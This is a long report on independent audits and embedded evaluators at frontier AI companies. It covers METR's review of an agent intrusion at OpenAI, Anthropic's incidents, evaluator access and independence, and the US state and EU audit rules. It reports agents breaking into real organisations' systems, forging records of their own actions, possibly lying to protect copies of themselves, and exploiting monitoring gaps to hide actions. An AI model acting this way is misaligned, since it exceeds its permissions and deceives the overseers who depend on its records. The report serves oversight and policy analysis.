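The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection in a draft, OpenAI provided a much broader set of 1,196.

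To test whether the broader set was complete, METR then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This test would catch a careless omission, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so a company that removed the same agents from both would pass.

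The investigators also had too many transcripts to read themselves. If the transcripts averaged just a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and many were longer, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, but it made mistakes, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of data. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that it had sometimes lied to protect them.

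Some of the evidence was also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful fakes would be harder to find. Auditors normally worry that a company might forge its records, but here an honest company could hand over records that its own models had falsified.

#### What happened afterwards

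OpenAI used the investigation in its own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not vouch for. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account. METR states that the text marks every redaction important to its conclusions. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which a reader would need to know to judge whether the next model will behave the same way.

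METR is unusually frank about its incentives. It relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and editing choices but that it stands by its conclusions. Even readers who believe this may suspect that a body with a legal right to investigate would have written a tougher report.

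### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic then searched its own records for similar accidents. It examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In each case, Claude was supposed to find hidden information in a fictional setting. The accidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluation partners, so a review would need to examine the evaluator's conduct as well as the developer's.

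According to The Record, Anthropic said it was working with METR on an outside review that would give METR access to all the transcripts. Anthropic also planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one incident. METR does not appear to have published any findings, so its review can't yet be used to support or contradict Anthropic's account.

How much METR can check depends on what "all transcripts" covers. With only the records of the three known incidents, METR could explain what went wrong in them but could not tell whether Anthropic had missed others. Spot checks of the full set would hardly help. If three more incidents were hidden among the 141,006 runs, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 2% chance of including at least one, and METR would need to check around 89,000 for a 95% chance. It would do better to run its own search over every record, with different search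 terms from Anthropic's.

### Reviews of what the company chose to show

Critics object that an outsider who sees only what a company chooses to show can't know what is missing. This is mostly true of a review's scope. OpenAI's agreement kept METR from examining the company's own decisions, which were probably the most embarrassing part of the story. Anthropic chose which claims to include in its risk reports and what evidence to offer for them.

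The objection is weaker when the reviewer can ask for more than the company first provided. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure because METR asked for details, and OpenAI handed over four times as many transcripts after METR complained about the first selection. But METR had no way to force either company to cooperate, and a company with something to hide could have refused or run out of time.

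Reviewers can reduce the problem by publishing what they asked for and did not get. METR partly does this by listing the topics outside its scope and explaining the gaps in its data. A reader can then see that the Hugging Face investigation did not cover safeguards, and won't mistake the omission for approval. Such disclosure doesn't help with records the reviewer never learns exist, which is why the higher AALs require continuous monitoring.

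Companies could also agree to the terms of an outside review before an incident happens. OpenAI negotiated the scope of METR's review after the attack, when it knew far more about what had happened than METR did. In the US, federal investigators of air accidents have legal powers to obtain evidence, and the airline does not choose their questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. With a complete log, the reviewer could choose which incidents to examine.

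A company also chooses the standard its evidence must meet. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous people, according to The Next Web. By August 2026 it covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help dangerous people but did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who checked only whether the evidence supported that conclusion could honestly agree with it, just as the EU's auditors could pass platforms that had written their own benchmarks.

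## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but is based inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had to ask OpenAI for each set of records, and its investigators left after six days. Embedded evaluators can search many records themselves, stay for months and hear about problems from the employees they sit beside. Anthropic began giving six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026. OpenAI promised the same access but has so far offered less.

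### Two promises in September

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI added a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

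Neither company had been giving evaluators that much freedom. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

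### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its plan to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is good as far as daily presence goes, because an examiner who works at the bank can ask about a strange trade the next morning, before the bank has had the time to prepare that it would have before an annual visit.

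Embedded evaluators lack the powers of bank examiners. In the US, examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can question its officers under oath. A bank does not invite or choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their conclusions. The regulators they work for can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. By contrast, Anthropic chose METR, and since the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could presumably decline to continue it.

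Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners if they are free to publish. US bank examination reports are confidential, and the public rarely learns what they contain unless the bank fails. Evaluators can warn customers and legislators much earlier. They also need that freedom more, because publicity is almost the only pressure they can apply.

Examiners with legal power don't always use it in time. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had warned it about weaknesses in its risk management before it collapsed in March 2023, but they had not forced the bank to fix them.

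### The fight over publication

The companies had promised editorial freedom, but two people familiar with the first negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One person said the measures being discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Monitoring would protect secrets but seriously hamper the evaluators, since an engineer with doubts about a release is unlikely to share them while another employee is watching.

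Both companies disputed parts of the report. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

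The more information counts as confidential, the more control a right to redact gives a company. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing any confidential information without the company's consent. Developers have an obvious reason to keep their training methods secret, since rivals would like to copy them, but evaluators need those details to explain whether a model may have learned to hide its reasoning. A company that redacts them can remove the evidence for a finding without objecting to the finding itself.

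In a public letter that September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. On 14 October, according to Reuters, METR proposed that developers also let evaluators interview staff privately, disclose redactions and limits on access, and publish promptly. A report on a model's dangers is much less useful if it comes out after the company has replaced the model.

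### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement the day after METR published its proposal. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

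METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

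METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A company can reasonably want some experience with an evaluator before sharing secrets, but meanwhile Anthropic can block an outside opinion on one of the worst harms its models could cause. If SecureBio's review never appeared, outsiders could not tell whether it was late or Anthropic had refused permission.

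METR's staff also cannot see the three kinds of information that METR may have to leave out of its reports. Excluding customer data is the easiest to justify, though some misuse of Claude may be visible only in that data. Excluding legally privileged information could do more harm than it seems, because companies often have their lawyers run the internal investigation after a serious accident, which can make the resulting interviews and memos privileged. METR might then have full access to the logs of an incident but not to the company's best account of who made the mistake.

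A model's architecture, or basic design, affects how much of its reasoning appears in its chain of thought, where people can read it. METR can still examine how readable a current model's reasoning is, but it may find it harder to predict whether the next model's reasoning will be as readable without seeing the designs.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But the first embedded evaluator it named, in September, was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and checking whether they behave as intended.

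Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In their open letter, the evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition.

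The arrangement resembles Arthur Andersen's work as both auditor and consultant to Enron. Even if Anthropic provides only a small share of Accenture's income, a harsh report from Faculty would be awkward for the people at Accenture who run the joint business with Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. He may well be sincere, but readers would have more reason to trust Faculty if someone else paid for its work.

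Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for funding. It gives Faculty less access and weaker publication rights than it gives METR. These restrictions limit the harm a lenient report could do, but they would also make it harder for Faculty to prove its independence by publishing a critical one.

METR is funded mainly by donations. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, as its *Featured Research* page discloses.

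The donations make METR much harder to punish financially, but they would not last long if it tried to cover the whole industry. The more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could plausibly cost $5 million a year per developer. At that price, auditing six developers would use up the $71 million in a little over two years, and METR has plenty of other work to fund.

Donors can also create conflicts of interest. If some of the money that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity reached an evaluator of Anthropic, a damaging report could reduce the evaluator's future income. An evaluator could refuse such gifts or at least publish the names of its large donors.

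Even with donations, METR depends on the companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Embedding evaluators might make this worse, because six people working inside a company have more to lose than a team testing a model over the internet.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

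Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denies leaking any.

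Wang has not tied her dismissal to contact with evaluators in the same way, but she warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, that the dismissals had discouraged open discussion. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

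OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and that OpenAI told the newspaper the misconduct went further. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and writes that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers.

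That is weak evidence, because those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI has not publicly described any disclosure that broke its rules. Privacy and employment law may limit what it can publish about former staff, but it could have told the three privately what they had done. Korbak and Balesni both say it gave them no specifics.

The dismissals may discourage OpenAI's staff from talking to evaluators, whichever account is true. If Korbak did share something he shouldn't have, his former colleagues still don't know what it was, so it is safest for them to tell evaluators as little as possible. Embedded evaluators can read logs on their own, but they often need an engineer to tell them which logs are worth reading.

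Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. It signed a new but narrow agreement with METR the following month.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. It linked the plan to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

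| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI decides which staff it can speak to freely |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | The work covers less than METR proposed |
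| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training to find and fix problems | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring.

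Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and some of them are good. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the work, but concludes that the access is "nothing like employee level".

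None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

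Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it can't, and OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from having rumors published. But combined with the approved list, it makes a private warning unlikely, because an employee who was not on the list would have to speak up with OpenAI's knowledge just weeks after it fired three colleagues.

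OpenAI defends the programme by arguing that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims. A narrow assignment has advantages. Apollo has four specific claims to test, including one about whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and a clear answer on one of them could be more useful than a general impression of the company.

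Still, the promise in September was employee-like access, and Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the approved lists and the missing Slack access come from other sources too.)

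The most serious gap is in what OpenAI has asked the four evaluators to examine. Mowshowitz points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo or METR might detect agents behaving as they did before the Hugging Face attack, but none of the four has been asked to judge the managers who resumed those tests.

Goodfire also differs from METR as an organisation. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

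### What embedded evaluators have published

The clearest published finding comes from a pilot at OpenAI before either company made its promise. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to spend three weeks, starting on 21 July, looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. The two researchers found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

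In the pilot, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers if it did. Some of the secrecy makes sense, because a detailed list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

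Since its agreement with Anthropic, METR has also published two reviews of the company's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, which is mildly reassuring, although a veto can influence what people write even if the company never uses it.

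The second review, from 5 November, covers the risks of automated research and development. METR lists it as an external review and does not mention the embedded team, so it is unclear whether the new access contributed to it. The four organisations at OpenAI had barely started work by late November. There will be no real evidence that the new publication terms work until an evaluator with employee-like access publishes a finding that embarrasses either company.

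### Whether six people are enough

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Evaluators with employee-level access also get as many documents as employees do, so METR's team could spend most of its time just keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, six evaluators each working 1,900 hours a year would have a little over two hours a year for each employee.

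The evaluators don't need to check everyone at the company, because the people who train models, test them and approve releases are a much smaller group, and auditors work from samples. Suppose the company makes 200 important safety decisions in a year, and METR examines 30 at random. If 20 of the 200 broke the company's own policy, METR would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 15%. A team of six can therefore tell whether a company is generally careless, but it could easily miss a single bad decision that leads to a disaster.

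Employee-like access improves these odds because the evaluators don't have to choose at random. They can follow up on a worried message or sit in on a meeting about a delayed test. They can also have AI models search the records, though METR's experience after the Hugging Face attack suggests this helps less than one might hope.

Krell wants Anthropic to increase the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable, which would require many more qualified people. Placing six METR employees at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, most of METR's staff even on the highest estimate from January 2026. If the companies barred evaluators embedded at one from working at another, METR could not share people between them.

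Rotating evaluators would stretch their limited numbers further. Banking regulators rotate examiners because people who spend years at one bank tend to adopt its assumptions. Anthropic's staff are supposed to treat the METR team like colleagues. This should help the team learn more, but after a year or two the team may also find it harder to write that those colleagues have been reckless.

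## Audit rules for frontier developers: the White House accord, state laws and the EU code

Illinois is the first US state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. Until then, most outside checks in the US depend on companies' promises. Six companies agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord. Companies that sign the EU code of practice agree to outside tests of their riskiest models.

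### The White House accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" in its text. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
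2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
4. have an independent committee of its board receive all these reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they should operate. If a developer sets an alarm to go off when an agent has made 50 unauthorised attempts to reach the internet, the auditor can confirm that the alarm works without considering whether it should go off at the first attempt. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An audit under the accord should expose that gap if OpenAI had meant to monitor those tests, but perhaps not if it had left them out on purpose.

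According to National Law Review, the accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and doesn't require companies to publish the results. No federal agency approves the auditors or supervises the companies, and there are no penalties. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" suggests that work well short of a full audit would count.

Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company that ignored it would mostly risk embarrassment. Investors might sue if the company falsely told them it had an independent auditor, but it could avoid that by saying very little.

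### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
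| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place, and held a board committee meeting to review its compliance |

The timing is a little odd, because companies have to hire the auditor a month before they settle the minimum standards for the controls it will check. An auditor that starts early could criticise the draft standards, but it would then be auditing companies against rules it had helped to write. The committee may have little to review in January, since even an AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks. The companies said only that they would "aim" to hold the January meeting.

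The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, named no auditors. OpenAI has linked its agreements with four assessors to the accord. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is the closest match to the accord's audit, but that agreement is still provisional. Anthropic could cite METR's embedded team or Accenture. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named any auditors.

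### Independent directors at companies their founders control

The accord does not define an independent committee. US stock exchanges generally count a director as independent if she doesn't work for the company and has no significant business with it. A director who meets that standard can still owe her seat to one person. At Meta and SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have enough votes to replace a director who insists on delaying a model.

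SpaceX could assign the work the accord calls for to its audit committee, the only board committee that must be fully independent. It would then comply without appointing anyone who understands AI. The committee would also be reviewing promises made by Musk, who signed the accord for xAI and can remove the committee's members.

Such a committee could still do some good, because directors who have read an auditor's warning that a model can evade its monitoring cannot later claim they didn't know. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, can hold directors liable for consciously ignoring serious warnings. Few of SpaceX's shareholders own enough stock to bring a similar case. But a director at either company could resign in protest, and because both companies are listed, the company would have to disclose the disagreement.

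The founders could strengthen these committees without giving up any votes. They could let each committee hire the auditor, as audit committees have done for company accounts since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and meet the auditor without executives present. The accord requires neither, and executives can choose the auditor in December, before the committee has met.

The committee's power to act is also unclear. It is supposed to "ensure" that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not give it authority to stop a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has that authority. A committee at Meta or SpaceX would have it only if the board granted that authority, and the founder could elect a board that revoked it.

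### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) notes that it is very similar to California's and New York's, except for the audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, if the company and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that this covers Anthropic and OpenAI. A wealthy start-up with no revenue would not need an audit, even if it had trained an enormous model.

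#### What the auditor examines

From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic if, for example, a model could help someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people with a biological weapon. The companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

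The yearly audit covers all these duties. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. The framework has to address models that get around oversight during internal use, so an Illinois audit could cover the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack.

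However, each company writes its own framework and sets the threshold at which an ability counts as dangerous. A developer could raise that threshold and get a clean audit for following the weaker rule. The Act would require it to publish its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would at least see the change.

A separate part of the Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, but the audit doesn't have to check whether they do. The auditor would look at how the framework deals with incidents, but could miss that the company had reported one late or not at all.

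#### Who may do the audit

The first draft of the Illinois bill was vague about auditors' qualifications. The state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then amended the bill to require auditors to show competence, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

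The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act does not define. Owning shares surely counts. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might count too, and so might the free model access that METR accepts. The Act doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically, and a company could drop a strict auditor after one year.

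The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention a right to test models or interview staff, though an auditor could reasonably argue that it can't judge the controls without doing both.

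#### Publication and penalties

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself and must explain them as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general also gets the redacted copy. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An audit at AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, so a company could pay less for skipping its first audit than for having a thorough one.

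The audit may still have more effect than one would expect from these sums, because a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. A critical report would give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit and give journalists and customers something to ask about. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, an employer can publish a terrible result and still comply.

### California: rules for auditors without compulsory audits

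California's *SB 1047* would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026 he signed two narrower bills that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

The first of these, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognising them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff and can reach conclusions without the audited company controlling them. The company may pay for the assessment at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons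 such as misleading reports or conflicts of interest.

Each recognised organisation must report to the agency and the legislature once a year on its methods and any changes in its funding. It does not have to include its findings on any particular company in the report.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must register first. To register, an auditor supplies its certifications, a short description of its services and its operating procedure, but doesn't have to pass an examination (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

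Rules of conduct bar a registered auditor from auditing its own work or taking a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have made the auditor wait 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets it join the company as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who expects a job offer has a reason to be lenient. The law is stricter about moves in the other direction, since a former employee who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

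The auditor must report what it could not assess and any important gaps in its access. This information would be very useful to the public, but the report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it.

Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules, so they don't have to comply with two sets of independence rules. But those rules don't guarantee that an accountant can tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

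Illinois requires audits but has no body that supervises the auditors, while California will supervise auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. The California register may not even apply to an auditor working on an Illinois report, because "state law" presumably means California law.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to *AI Roundup 150* (Artificial Ignorance, 2025). It does not require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's yearly audit as a significant step beyond both New York's law and California's.

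The White House accord creates no federal duty either, though its signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". Illinois has allowed for this by letting developers satisfy its Act through federal rules instead, provided those rules require audits at least roughly as strict. The accord itself would be hard to treat as equivalent because it has no penalties or reporting rules. Congress could still override the state laws, which Trump tried to do by executive order in December 2025.

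### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice of July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

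A company that signs the safety chapter must have qualified, independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. The main risks are help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The company can skip the outside tests if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough (the code's example is a public call lasting 20 working days) and could not appoint any. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

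The exemption for a failed search deals with a shortage of evaluators. Without it, a company might have to delay a model for months or hire an unqualified evaluator. But the company has a lot of influence over whether its search succeeds, because it sets the fee, the deadline and the rules on publication. If METR and Apollo turned down a contract that let the company block their findings, the company could argue that it had tried and failed to find an evaluator.

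A company that uses an exemption has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, but not to the public. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without disclosing an outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks, for example, readers could not tell whether an exemption applied.

The code also requires less than an audit, because the evaluators test a model and don't have to examine how the company runs. Its main advantage is that it is backed by the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks its duties under the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annualised revenue would be about $2 billion, or roughly 680 times the largest single fine in Illinois. A company that breaks the code has not necessarily broken the Act, though,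 because it may comply with the Act in another way.

### The rules compared

| Rules | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Assessment of the company's controls, by voluntary agreement | The company | Whatever the company publishes | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The company | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
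| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None required | The company, if it wants an audit | Information about auditors | Auditors can lose their recognition or registration |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Nobody | The company's safety protocols | Up to $3 million, but not for lacking an audit |
| EU code | Tests of riskier models, with two exemptions | The company | A summary at most | Up to 3% of revenue under the AI Act |

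### Who would check the auditors

#### Accreditation

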